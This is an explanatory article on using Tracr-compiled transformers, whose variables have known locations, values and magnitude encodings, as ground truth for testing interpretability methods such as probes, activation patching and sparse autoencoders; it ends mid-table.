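# Compiled transformers with magnitude-coded variables as a ground truth for interpretability methods

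## Background: why interpretability methods need networks with a known answer

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network computes its output, using the network's weights (the numbers set by training) and its activations (the numbers it computes for a particular input). A typical finding is that one component counts open brackets, or that one direction in the activations tracks whether a statement is negative. Nobody wrote down the algorithm that a trained network runs, so researchers have no specification to check such findings against, and they can mistake a method that gives plausible but wrong accounts for one that gives correct accounts. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) compares the field to people trying to invent a microscope lens who have never been able to point it at a shape they already know.

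Networks that behave identically can use different mechanisms. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) describes two small networks that detect the letter pair "ab". One tests for the pair with a single joint rule, while the other checks separately whether the previous letter is "a" and whether the current letter is "b", then combines the results. Their outputs match at all 98 scored positions in the 30 possible strings of one to four letters from a two-letter alphabet. A correct explanation of one network's mechanism would be wrong for the other, and scores on those strings would not reveal the error.

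Intervening on the activations gives stronger evidence. If an explanation is correct, it should predict how the output changes when an experimenter overwrites part of the network's internal state. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that this test needs validating too, because there are many ways to overwrite an activation and several formulas for scoring the match between prediction and result, and the choice affects the verdict. To find out which protocol separates true explanations from false ones, researchers would need networks whose true explanation they already knew. Some studies use explanations that people worked out by hand as a stand-in, but these take a lot of work and can be wrong. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a well-known account of how transformers pick up patterns from earlier text, which later work had to amend even for small networks.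 *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists the lack of standard evaluation as a persistent problem, along with results on hand-picked examples and missing comparisons with simple baselines. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) notes that no exact ground truth about internal states exists for networks that process natural language.

The alternative is to start from the answer and build a network that implements it. Tracr, a Google DeepMind compiler introduced by Lindner and colleagues, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer that executes it, so every variable in the program has a known place in the network. Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) did something similar with another programming language and a modified transformer in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*. They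 say they understand the contribution of every neuron and connection because they designed the network.

Tracr can use magnitude coding, which stores a number as the size of the activation along one direction. The values 0.25 and 0.5 then differ only in the size of that activation. Few published experiments test interpretability methods directly on variables of this kind, but the construction is exact enough that we can work out part of what a method should find by arithmetic alone.

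### What a transformer computes

A transformer takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or word fragments in a language model and single symbols in the toy networks here. It keeps one vector (a list of numbers) for each position in the sequence. The vector starts as an encoding of the token and its position, and every layer reads it and adds something to it. Since layers only add, the vector serves as a memory that early layers can use to pass results to later ones. This is the residual stream. A layer consists of an attention part and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, and updates the stream *h* in two steps:

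*h′* = *h* + Attn(*h*)

*h″* = *h′* + MLP(*h′*)

After any number of layers, the residual stream equals the initial encoding plus the sum of everything the components have written to it. This is a slight simplification for most transformers, which also rescale the vector at each layer. Tracr's networks omit the rescaling, so the sum is exact.

Only attention moves information between positions, because the MLP applies one fixed nonlinear function to each position separately. An attention head computes a score for every pair of positions, and a softmax turns the scores for each receiving position *t* into positive weights *A*(*t*, *s*) that sum to 1. The head averages the vectors *h*(*s*) with these weights, multiplies the result by a fixed matrix *W*, and adds the product, Σₛ *A*(*t*, *s*) · *W h*(*s*), to position *t*. A circuit is the subset of these components, with the connections between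 them, that carries out a given computation.

### RASP: programs in the shape of a transformer

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduces RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to what a transformer's attention and feed-forward layers can do. Its variables are called sequence operations, or s-ops, and each holds one value for every position of the input. The basic ones are `tokens` and `indices`. For the input "hello", `tokens` gives h, e, l, l, o and `indices` gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4.

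RASP has two kinds of instruction. An elementwise instruction computes each position's new value from the values at that position, as an MLP does. For example, `3*indices` on "hello" gives 0, 3, 6, 9, 12. A select-aggregate instruction corresponds to an attention head. The select step applies a yes-or-no rule to each pair of values from two s-ops and produces a square table, the selector, with one row for each receiving position. The aggregate step then averages, for each row, the values at the positions that the row selects.

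Lindner and colleagues work through an example with the three-token input "abc". The rule is "less than", the left-hand side is `indices` (0, 1, 2), the right-hand side is the fixed sequence 1, 0, 2, and the values to average are 10, 20, 30.

| Receiving position | Compare with | Is 0 less? | Is 1 less? | Is 2 less? | Values selected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | yes | no | no | 10 | 10 |
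| 1 | 0 | no | no | no | none | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | yes | yes | no | 10, 20 | 15 |

The sequence 10, 20, 30 becomes 10, 0, 15. The middle value is 0 because the middle row selects nothing and RASP fills in a default. A real attention head cannot select nothing, because its weights always sum to 1. Tracr therefore requires every input to begin with a beginning-of-sequence token, and a head attends to that token when the program selects no other position.

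The 15 matters more for how a network should store numbers, because it is not one of the three original values. If a network stores a number as the size of an activation, averaging 10 and 20 gives 15 directly. In a one-hot, or categorical, encoding, each possible value has its own direction, which is 1 when the variable has that value and 0 otherwise. The same average then puts half a unit on the "10" direction and half a unit on the "20" direction, which is not the code for 15. Lindner and colleagues therefore describe averaging as natural for numerical encodings but not for categorical ones, and in Tracr the programmer marks each s-op as one or the other.

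The running example, `frac_prevs`, is a three-line program that computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". The first line sets `is_x` to 1 where the token is "x" and 0 elsewhere. The second selects all positions up to and including the current one, and the third averages `is_x` over them. On the input x, a, c, x, the variable `is_x` is 1, 0, 0, 1 and the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. In the compiled network, the first MLP computes `is_x` and the attention head after it computes `frac_prevs`. Both variables are magnitude-coded.

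### Three families of method

A probe is a small model, often a linear one, that an experimenter trains to predict a variable from the activations at one place in the network. A probe recovers a variable if it predicts the value correctly, or with a small error when the variable is continuous, on inputs outside its training data. Experimenters often treat a probe's score at a layer as a measure of how well that layer represents the variable. Barez and colleagues caution that a good score shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it, and that a poor score does not show that the information is absent. The `frac_prevs` network illustrates the first caution. Its initial encoding already has a direction for the token "x", which holds the same information as `is_x`, so a probe for `is_x` can score perfectly at the input, before the MLP has written the variable.

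Activation patching, which many papers call interchange intervention, tests whether the network uses an activation. The experimenter runs the network on a base input, replaces one activation with its value on a second input, the source, and records the output. Patching recovers a variable when the output changes exactly as it would if the experimenter made the same swap inside the program. For example, suppose the base is x, a, c, x, the source is x, x, c, x, and the experimenter patches `is_x` only at the second position. The 0 there becomes a 1, so the output should change from 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 to 1, 1, 2/3, 3/4. If the network outputs anything else, the patched activation is not `is_x`, or not all of it. Ablation instead replaces the activation with a fixed value, such as zero or its average, and the result depends on which value is used. Replacing `is_x` with zeros makes every output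 0. Replacing it with its average over the base input, 1/2, makes every output 1/2, which happens to be correct at the second and fourth positions.

Probes and patching both need a candidate variable to test, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to find candidates. SAEs are motivated by superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions, so a single coordinate need not have a single meaning. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. An SAE approximates an activation vector *h* by *Dz*, where the columns of *D* form a large learned dictionary of directions, called latents, and *z* gives the amount of each. Training minimises ‖*h* − *Dz*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁, and the second term pushes most entries of *z* to zero.

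Gupta and colleagues say that a successful method, applied to a network with a known circuit, should recover the values of the circuit's nodes. This suggests one latent per possible value for a one-hot variable, and a single latent whose activation rises in proportion to the variable for a magnitude-coded one. They did not test this, because each of their networks performs one task and has too few features to show superposition.

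### Location, value and encoding

For each variable in a compiled network, we know where the network computes it, what value it has on a given input, and how the activations encode that value. In the example above, `is_x` is computed in the first MLP, has the values 1, 0, 0, 1, and is encoded as the size of the activation along one reserved direction. A method can be right about one of these properties and give no information about the others.

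Patching a whole component carries over whatever the component wrote, in whatever form, so it gives the same result for a one-hot variable as for a magnitude-coded one. A perfect score confirms the variable's location and value but not its encoding. Barez and colleagues make the general point that, in trained networks, finding the component with the largest causal effect does not reveal how it represents the information.

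Similarly, the error of a linear probe that predicts a number doesn't show whether the network stores that number as a magnitude or one-hot. Suppose a variable takes the values 0, 1 and 2. If the network stores it as a magnitude, the probe needs only one weight on one direction. If the network stores it one-hot, the probe can put weights of 0, 1 and 2 on the three directions, and the weighted sum equals the variable exactly, so the error is zero in both cases.

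Lindner and colleagues used gradient descent to compress a compiled sorting program into a smaller residual stream. The compressed network still sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs no longer matched those of the original. They traced the mismatch to the variable that holds each token's target position. The compiler had stored this variable one-hot, while the compressed network appeared to store it along a single dimension, so the compiler's label for the encoding was now wrong.

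Encoding also determines which tools can work. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) uses Tracr networks to study a conjunction, "the previous token is A and the current token is B". A readout that adds up coordinates is enough if the analyst's coordinates include a detector for the whole conjunction, but if they include only a detector for each token, the readout needs the product of the two. The network's computation is the same in both cases. In a trained network, nobody gives the analyst the right coordinates in advance.

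Benchmarks differ in which of the three answers they contain. Gupta and colleagues train new networks to follow Tracr programs by matching whole attention heads and MLPs to the program's steps. This fixes where each step happens, but not which directions inside a component hold the result. The benchmark in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) builds on those networks, with 84 circuits and 163 annotated components. It gives a language-model agent the circuit's location and has the agent identify each component's role. Neither benchmark includes a known answer for the encoding.

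## Compiling a program into weights

Tracr calculates a transformer's weights directly from a RASP program, with no training. Lindner and colleagues describe six steps:

1. Turn the program into a graph of operations.
2. List the values that each s-op can take.
3. Build an attention block or an MLP block for each operation.
4. Assign the blocks to layers.
5. Give each s-op its own directions in the residual stream and join the blocks into one model.
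6. Write out the weight matrices.

The compiler translates the program into matrices through an intermediate language called Craft, in which every direction has a label. A label with a colon, such as `tokens:x`, stands for one value of a one-hot variable, and a label without one, such as `is_x`, stands for a magnitude-coded variable. An operation in Craft can be as simple as "add the amount on `tokens:x` to `is_x`". The labels can still be used to look up what each direction in the finished network represents.

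### The graph and the value sets

The three lines of `frac_prevs` are `is_x = (tokens == "x")`, `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)` and `frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)`. The graph begins at `tokens` and `indices` and has an arrow wherever one operation uses the result of another. `tokens` feeds `is_x`, `indices` feeds the selector `prevs`, and both feed the output, `frac_prevs`.

Each s-op has a finite set of possible values, because the programmer fixes the vocabulary and the maximum input length before compiling. The compiler starts with the vocabulary for `tokens` and the position numbers for `indices`, then works through the graph, applying each elementwise function to every value on its input's list. It applies a two-input function to every pair of values, including pairs that never occur together. Suppose a program adds 1 to `indices` and then subtracts `indices` from the result.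 The answer is always 1, but with four positions the compiler lists every whole number from −2 to 4. A one-hot encoding of the answer therefore gets seven directions, six of which stay at zero on every input, while a magnitude encoding gets one direction whatever the list contains.

The list still matters for a magnitude-coded variable that a later MLP reads, because the MLP uses the list to divide up the number line.

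### MLP blocks

An elementwise operation becomes an MLP block, which computes ReLU(*hW*₁)*W*₂, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If the input is one-hot, the block is a lookup table. For `is_x`, the path from `tokens:x` to the `is_x` direction has weight 1, and the paths from all other tokens have weight 0. For a function of two one-hot variables *a* and *b*, the first layer has one hidden unit, ReLU(*a*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ − 1), for each pair of values. It equals 1 only when *a* has its *i*-th value and *b* has its *j*-th. The second layer looks up the answer for the pair. Two variables with ten values each need 100 hidden units.

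A magnitude-coded input has no separate direction for each value, so a plain lookup cannot work. The first layer instead cuts the number line into buckets, one around each value on the list, and the second layer assigns an output to each bucket. Two ReLU units are enough to mark an edge *t* between two buckets:

*S*ₜ(*x*) = ReLU(*k*(*x* − *t*)) − ReLU(*k*(*x* − *t*) − 1)

This function is 0 up to *t*, rises in a straight line over a width of 1/*k*, and is 1 from there on. Let the listed values be *v*₀ < *v*₁ < …, and put an edge *t*ᵢ midway between *v*ᵢ₋₁ and *v*ᵢ. The block can then approximate any function *f* by

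*f*(*v*₀) + Σᵢ [*f*(*v*ᵢ) − *f*(*v*ᵢ₋₁)] · *S*(*x*), with the edge of each *S* at *t*ᵢ.

Suppose we add a line to `frac_prevs` that outputs 1 where the fraction is above 0.6 and 0 elsewhere. With up to four tokens, the possible fractions are 0, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 1. The function changes only between 1/2 and 2/3, so only the edge at 7/12 gets a non-zero weight. With *k* = 100, the input 2/3 gives 8.33 − 7.33 = 1, and the input 1/2 gives 0.

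The MLP therefore computes a step function, even when the original function is smooth. In this example, changing the activation from 0.50 to 0.55 has no effect on the output, and 0.60 gives the same output as 2/3, so a small edit to a magnitude-coded variable may not change the output even though the network uses the variable.

The buckets can also be wrong if the list of possible values is incomplete. Lindner and colleagues say that their heuristics find a superset of the values that an s-op can take, but the published code uses a narrower rule for averages of a 0/1 variable, listing only 0 and 1/*n* for each length *n*. With four tokens, this gives 0, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and 1 but omits 2/3 and 3/4. The edge above 1/2 then moves to 3/4, so 2/3 falls into the bucket for 1/2, and by this arithmetic the compiled network outputs 0 where the program outputs 1. This doesn't affect the original `frac_prevs`,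 because no MLP reads its output.

### Attention blocks

The compiler turns a select-aggregate operation into an attention head, which has one matrix for the scores between positions and another for the information it moves. It builds the score matrix from a table with a row for each possible value at the receiving position and a column for each possible value at the sending position. Each entry is 1 where the selector's rule holds and 0 elsewhere. For `prevs`, the entry in row *i* and column *j* is 1 when *j* ≤ *i*. Both variables are one-hot, so multiplying the two positions' vectors by the table picks out a single entry.

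Scores of 0 and 1 are too close together for a softmax, which would leave a lot of weight on positions the program does not select. On the input x, a, c, x, the correct output at the "a" is 1/2, but a head with these raw scores would give about 0.41. The compiler therefore multiplies all scores by 100, the inverse temperature of the softmax, so a selected position gets *e*¹⁰⁰ times the weight of an unselected one.

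The beginning-of-sequence token (bos) gets a score of 1/2 before the multiplication and 50 after it. This is far below the score of a selected position and far above the score of an unselected one, so if the selector picks nothing, the head puts almost all of its weight on bos and writes the default value, 0. The table shows the scores in the `frac_prevs` head and the resulting output.

| Receiving token | Score of bos | Score of x | Score of a | Score of c | Score of second x | `is_x` averaged over | Output |
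|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 50 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| a | 50 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1/2 |
| c | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1/3 |
| second x | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 |

At the "a", each of the two selected positions gets almost exactly half of the weight, and bos gets about 10⁻²². The head's averages are therefore slightly inexact, but the error is far smaller than the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic. Here the second matrix reads the `is_x` direction and writes the weighted average to the `frac_prevs` direction.

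### Layers and directions

A transformer alternates attention and MLP layers, and an operation has to come after everything it depends on. The compiler chooses a layer for each block based on the length of the longest path from the input to that block, then merges layers where blocks can run in parallel. Lindner and colleagues describe this as a heuristic that always gives a correct order but sometimes uses more layers than necessary.

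In `frac_prevs`, the MLP that computes `is_x` must come before the attention head, but the architecture begins with attention. The model therefore has four layers, and the first attention layer and the last MLP do nothing. Lindner and colleagues also compile `pair_balance`, which runs `frac_prevs` on opening and closing parentheses separately and subtracts one result from the other. It also has four layers, because the two copies run in parallel and the last MLP does the subtraction.

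The compiler then gives each s-op its own set of directions in the residual stream, orthogonal to those of every other s-op. It reserves these directions in every layer, even where nothing uses the variable, so no variable overwrites another. In the 14-dimensional `frac_prevs` model, twelve dimensions hold the input encoding, which includes a direction called `one` that equals 1 at every position and supplies the constants that MLPs need. The other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`.

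On the input bos, x, a, c, x, the stream has these contents by the end of the run:

| Direction | Written by | bos | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token direction at 1 | input encoding | `tokens:bos` | `tokens:x` | `tokens:a` | `tokens:c` | `tokens:x` |
| Position direction at 1 | input encoding | none | `indices:0` | `indices:1` | `indices:2` | `indices:3` |
| `one` | input encoding | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
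| `is_x` | first MLP | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `frac_prevs` | second attention layer | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Each direction is also a single coordinate of the vector, so printing the activations reveals the variables. Lindner and colleagues call this unrealistic and suggest rotating the coordinates to hide the variables from simple inspection. The rotation leaves the computation unchanged, and a method that still succeeds afterward does not depend on the variables lying along the coordinate axes.

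The last step turns the Craft model into ordinary matrices. The compiler merges parallel blocks into single layers. It splits each head's score matrix into the query and key matrices that standard transformers use, and splits the matrix that moves information into value and output matrices. It sets the network's depth and width to fit the program.

### Counting with `selector_width`

Many programs need to count the positions a selector picks. An average doesn't give this count, because 1, 1 and 1, 1, 1 have the same average. RASP has an operation for this, `selector_width`, which Weiss and colleagues showed how to write using the language's other operations. Tracr instead implements `selector_width` with one attention head and one MLP, using the bos token.

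The head uses the selector's usual scores, but this time bos gets a score of 1 before the multiplication by 100, the same as a selected position. If the selector picks *w* positions, the head spreads its weight evenly over *w* + 1 positions. It reads a direction that is 1 at bos and 0 everywhere else, so the average it writes is exactly the weight on bos:

*x* = 1/(1 + *w*)

The MLP that follows recovers the count as *w* = 1/*x* − 1 and clears the result at the bos position.

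Lindner and colleagues use this in `sort_unique`, which sorts a sequence without repeats by counting how many tokens are smaller than each token. For the input 3, 1, 2 the counts are 2, 0, 1. The head writes 1/3, 1 and 1/2, and the MLP turns these back into 2, 0 and 1, the tokens' positions in the sorted sequence. A second head then moves each token to its position. To sort sequences with repeats, the program first adds a small multiple of `indices` to each value to break ties.

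The network therefore contains a magnitude-coded variable, *x*, that has no name in the RASP program. A probe or sparse autoencoder that found a direction with the values 1/3, 1 and 1/2 would be correct, but an evaluation based only on the program's s-ops would count it as an error. The ground truth for a compiled network has to come from the Craft model, which includes such intermediate variables.

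The function 1/*x* − 1 is curved, so the MLP needs the bucket construction, and the buckets get narrower as the count rises. The values for *w* = 0 and *w* = 1 are 1 and 1/2, but those for *w* = 6 and *w* = 7 are 1/7 and 1/8, only 0.018 apart. With *k* = 100 in the formula above, each edge needs a width of 0.01 to rise from 0 to 1, but 1/7 is only 0.009 above the edge between those two buckets. In a network for sequences of seven tokens, a count of 6 would therefore come out as about 6.1. The compiler has an exactness setting for its MLPs, which defaults to 100. According to the code's documentation, very large values cause numerical problems. If this setting is the slope *k*, as its description suggests, the counts are worth checking in counting programs compiled for long inputs.

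### Where ready-made programs come from

Tracr includes a library of programs for tasks such as reversing, sorting and counting, so researchers do not have to write every program themselves. Lindner and colleagues compiled programs for all the tasks that Weiss and colleagues described, after changing a few of the programs to suit the compiler. The most complex example they show checks whether a sequence with two kinds of brackets is balanced.

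Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) published *TracrBench*, a larger collection of 121 programs with their compiled transformers. They took most of the tasks from language models' suggestions and asked GPT-4 to write the programs. It got 49 right, and they wrote the other 72 by hand. In a separate test on 101 of the tasks, GPT-4 Turbo in its best setup solved 57, with up to five attempts at each. The same model solved 96% of the tasks in Python, so the difficulty lay in writing RASP rather than in the algorithms.

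A generated program was accepted only if it passed five checks. It had to run without errors, match a Python version of the task on 1,000 random inputs of up to ten tokens, pass Tracr's validator, compile into weights, and, once compiled, give the right answers on the same 1,000 inputs. The validator filters out some programs that Tracr would compile into a network that behaves differently from the original. The last check tests for such a mismatch directly by running the network.

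Most of the programs have three to ten RASP functions, but the largest has 43, and some compile into networks with 2.7 million parameters. Thurnherr and Scheurer recommend the collection for testing interpretability methods but not for developing them, because the weights are much sparser than those of trained networks and the matrices have very different ranks.

Some researchers still write their own programs, especially to compare several algorithms for one task. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, built six transformers that decide whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10. Four sort the list and compare the result with the expected sequence, and two count to find duplicates. Because they knew which algorithm each network used, they could test a measure of whether two networks use the same algorithm.

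DeepMind's repository contains the compiler, example programs and a notebook that displays a network's activations. According to a July 2024 copy of its README, Tracr is not an officially supported Google product. The compiler produces a model for Haiku, a neural-network library, and the developers expect users to convert the weights to other formats themselves. TracrBench already provides its 121 networks in the format of TransformerLens, a common interpretability library. The repository does not include the code that Lindner and colleagues used to train their compressed models.

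### What Tracr cannot compile

Magnitude coding works only without layer normalisation, a rescaling step that Tracr's networks leave out. In the `frac_prevs` example, the output is 1/2 at both the "a" and the second "x". The "x" position also has a 1 in the `is_x` direction, so its vector is longer. If a layer divided each vector by its length, the 1/2 would become 0.28 at the "a" and 0.24 at the "x", so the same value would have different magnitudes at the two positions.

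Programs also cannot freely combine selectors. RASP allows a rule such as "the token matches *and* the position is earlier", but an attention head compares only one pair of variables. The compiler could implement *and* by adding the two score tables. Positions that satisfy both rules would then score 2 and positions that satisfy only one would score 1, so a score of 3/2 for bos would separate them.

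The same sum fails for *or*, because the softmax would put nearly all the weight on positions that satisfy both rules and ignore those that satisfy only one. No other choice of scores solves this in general. For a given receiving position, the score of a sending position is a sum of one part for each variable, so satisfying the second rule changes the score by the same amount whether or not the position satisfies the first. But *or* requires the score to rise only if the position does not satisfy the first rule, and to stay the same if it does. Lindner and colleagues prove that the construction fails for all but a very restricted class of selectors.

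They therefore left out combined selectors, except in simple cases where both rules compare the same two variables. A programmer can work around the restriction by using an MLP to merge two variables into one whose values are pairs. The merged variable needs a direction for every pair, so two variables with ten values each become one with 100 directions.

Every selector is a yes-or-no rule, so a compiled head gives the same weight to each position it selects, while a trained head can weight them differently. Tracr's programs also output one definite value at each position, whereas a language model outputs a probability for every possible next token. By default, compiled heads can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, but the programmer can restrict them to earlier positions. With that restriction, `frac_prevs` no longer needs its own rule about positions, but the usual program for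 finding the length of the input stops working because it depends on later tokens. *ALTA* introduces another language and compiler that extend this approach to programs with loops.

The published code sets further limits on magnitude-coded variables:

- `tokens` and `indices` are always one-hot, and selectors can compare only one-hot variables. A magnitude can affect where a head attends only if an MLP first converts it to one-hot form.
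- An average must have the same encoding as the values that go into it.
- A numerical average accepts only the values 0 and 1. The earlier example that averages 10, 20 and 30 is valid RASP, but the compiler stops with an error.
- An MLP can combine two magnitude-coded variables only as a weighted sum, such as the subtraction in `pair_balance`. Multiplying two variables requires one-hot inputs and a one-hot output.

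The compiler does not catch every violation. If a head averages a one-hot variable over several positions with different values, the program still compiles, but the network gives wrong answers without warning. The validator can detect this only if the user runs it on an input where the problem occurs.

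## Choosing how a number is stored

Tracr stores an s-op in one-hot form unless the programmer marks it as numerical. This choice determines how much of the residual stream a variable takes up and which later operations can use it. A numerical variable also requires a choice of encoding, because one direction can hold a number in several ways.

### One-hot or numerical

A variable with ten possible values needs ten directions in one-hot form but only one as a magnitude. Lindner and colleagues add that one-hot coding often requires an extra decoding step. Arithmetic is also simpler with magnitudes, because an MLP can subtract one from another with a weighted sum, without the table of value pairs that one-hot inputs require.

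Attention is the main reason to use the extra directions that one-hot coding requires. Suppose a head compares a number *q* at the receiving position with a number *k* at the sending position. If both are one-hot with ten values, the head has a separate weight for each of the 100 pairs, so it can implement any rule. If both are magnitudes, the head can only form scores of the type α*qk* + β*q* + γ*k* + δ. For a given *q*, this is a straight line in *k*, so the highest score always goes to the largest or smallest *k* in the sequence. The head therefore cannot pick out the position where *k* equals *q* if the sequence also contains both smaller and larger values. This is why Tracr accepts only one-hot variables on both sides of a selector.

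The trade-off reverses for the values that a head moves, because the average of one-hot vectors is itself one-hot only if all the selected positions hold the same value. A program should therefore move a one-hot variable with a head that selects a single position, as the last head of the sorting program does.

Tracr's validator misses some violations of this rule. On a given input, it flags a one-hot average that is not one of the values being averaged. If a head selects three positions that hold 1, 2 and 3, the average is 2, so the check passes. But the network writes one third on each of three directions, which does not clearly represent any one value.

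### Three magnitude codes

A *proportional code* gives the variable its own direction, and the activation along that direction equals the value or a fixed multiple of it. This is Tracr's standard numerical encoding, used for both `is_x` and `frac_prevs`.

A *reciprocal code* also reserves a direction, but the activation is a curved function of the value. The attention head inside `selector_width` writes 1/(1 + *w*) for a count of *w*, so the activation falls as the count rises. The activations for counts *w* and *w* + 1 differ by 1/((1 + *w*)(2 + *w*)), which is 0.5 between counts of 0 and 1 but about 0.009 between 9 and 10.

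A *packed code* puts several variables on the same direction at different scales. If *a* and *b* are digits, the activation *a* + 0.1*b* holds both, and 3.7 means that *a* is 3 and *b* is 7.

These codes differ in how they fit the linear representation hypothesis, a common assumption in interpretability research that a network represents each feature as a direction and the feature's intensity as the activation along it. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) traces the current form of the hypothesis to Elhage and colleagues (2022), who also held that each feature is one-dimensional. Contrary to this last claim, Engels and colleagues (2024) found features that need several dimensions, and Olah (2024) replied that the claim about directions matters more. Smith (2024) separated a weak version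 of the hypothesis, that networks encode some concepts this way, from a strong version, that they encode all concepts so. Csordás and colleagues accept the weak version and reject the strong one.

The proportional code fits the hypothesis exactly. The reciprocal code also fits because the direction encodes only the count, although the intensity is 1/(1 + *w*) rather than *w*. Only the packed code violates it, because the activation along the direction mixes *a* and *b*, and no other direction separates them unless the network keeps another copy. A linear probe can read *a* only approximately from such an activation, with an error that depends on *b*.

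### Onion representations

Csordás and colleagues found a packed code in trained gated recurrent units (GRUs). A GRU reads a sequence one token at a time and keeps a single state vector, with gates that control how much each new token changes it. These GRUs were trained to read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order, so the state vector has to hold the whole sequence at the end of the input.

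The smallest networks, with 48 or 64 dimensions, close their gates gradually as the sequence goes on, so each token's vector enters the state at a smaller scale than the last. The vector's direction identifies the token, and its scale identifies the token's position. To repeat the sequence, the network outputs the token with the largest scale, receives it back as the next input, and subtracts it from the state, which leaves the next token as the largest. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network can reach each layer only after removing the one outside it.

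They also built a toy model in which each scale is 0.4 times the previous one. With any factor below 0.5, the scales of all later tokens add up to less than the current token's scale. For 0.4, they add up to at most about 0.67 of it (0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + …). All five training runs of this model reached perfect accuracy.

To test what the GRUs had learned, they edited the state vector to try to change tokens in the stored sequence. Two of the edits assume the linear hypothesis and swap a learned subspace between two inputs. One learns a subspace for each position, and the other for each pair of neighbouring tokens. The onion edit subtracts the old token's vector and adds the new one's, both multiplied by a scale learned for that position. The table shows how often the network repeated the intended sequence after each edit.

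| Size of state vector | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Subspace for each pair of neighbours | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Onion edit | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The evidence that the small networks use onion codes is that the onion edit works on them and the subspace edits fail. Both results are needed, because the onion edit also works on the large networks, which do have a subspace for each position. Csordás and colleagues suggest that it works there because the large networks' gates also close in order, which a position-dependent scale can imitate. They also checked that the subspace search can succeed in small networks. In 64-dimensional GRUs trained without their own outputs as input, the search for pairs of neighbours worked in 95% of cases and the onion edit in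 41%.

Space is a plausible reason for the difference. A linear code for nine positions with 30 possible tokens each needs 270 distinguishable directions, while an onion code needs only 30. But a network can read the tokens in an onion code only in order, which suits repetition and few other tasks. Csordás and colleagues expect that similar codes could appear in transformers, but they did not test this.

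### Relative magnitude in transformers

*Order by Scale*, a 2025 study, reports a related code in a small transformer with attention layers but no MLPs, which has to store ordered relations between items. The network stores a weighted sum of the items' vectors, and the relative size of the weights encodes the order. For example, *A* + 0.5*B* could stand for "A, then B", and 0.5*A* + *B* for "B, then A". Earlier theory suggested that the network would instead change an item's direction according to its role, for example by multiplying the item's vector by a role-specific matrix.

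An item's place depends on how its weight compares with the other item's, whereas in an onion code the size of one weight is enough. The study presents this as a challenge to the view that features in transformers are binary and independent, since a method that records only which features are active would give the same answer for both orders. This challenge is narrower than one to the linear hypothesis, because if *A* and *B* point in clearly different directions, each is still a direction with an intensity. The experiment used a constrained toy setting, and the study leaves the search for the same mechanism in language models to future work.

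### How much noise each code tolerates

The main drawback of storing more in one direction is sensitivity to noise. The table below gives the largest error that every activation can have without changing the decoded value, assuming the decoder picks the nearest possible value. The last column gives the same figure after rescaling each code so that its largest activation is 1, because a network can make any code more robust by using larger activations.

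| Code | What it stores | Directions | Largest activation | Smallest gap between values | Error tolerated | Error tolerated after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | one digit | 10 | 1 | not applicable | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Proportional | one digit | 1 | 9 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.056 |
| Reciprocal | a count from 0 to 9 | 1 | 1 | 0.011 | 0.0056 | 0.0056 |
| Packed, *a* + 0.1*b* | two digits | 1 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0051 |

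At their original scales, one-hot and proportional codes tolerate the same error for one digit. When activations cannot grow, a one-hot code still tolerates an error of 0.5 however many values it has, but the tolerance of a proportional code shrinks as the number of values increases. The packed code saves a direction, but after rescaling it tolerates an error of only 0.0051, the same as a proportional code for the whole numbers from 0 to 99.

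At the original scales, adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each activation has practically no effect on a one-hot or proportional digit. In the packed code, the noise pushes the activation past the midpoint to a neighbouring value about 32% of the time. Such an error can change both digits, as when noise turns 3.9 into 3.96 and the nearest value becomes 4.0. In the reciprocal code, a decoder would almost always identify a count of 0 correctly, but it would identify a count of 5 correctly only about 22% of the time.

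An uncompressed Tracr network has almost no noise, but noise matters in practice if directions overlap or the network runs at low numerical precision. For example, bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, can represent numbers between 8 and 16 only in steps of 0.0625. The rounding error is at most 0.031, so two packed digits can still be recovered. A third digit, 0.01*c*, would be unreliable once *a* is 2 or more. Csordás and colleagues nevertheless found that their GRUs use onion codes easily in this format, possibly because many dimensions hold redundant copies.

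### Turning a magnitude into classes

A network often has to turn a magnitude into a choice, such as which token to output. One direction is enough for this, even when there are many classes. Give each class *k* the score

*kv* − *k*²/2

where *v* is the magnitude. This equals *v*²/2 − (*v* − *k*)²/2. The first term is the same for every class, so the score is highest for the *k* nearest to *v*. For *v* = 3:

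| Class *k* | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
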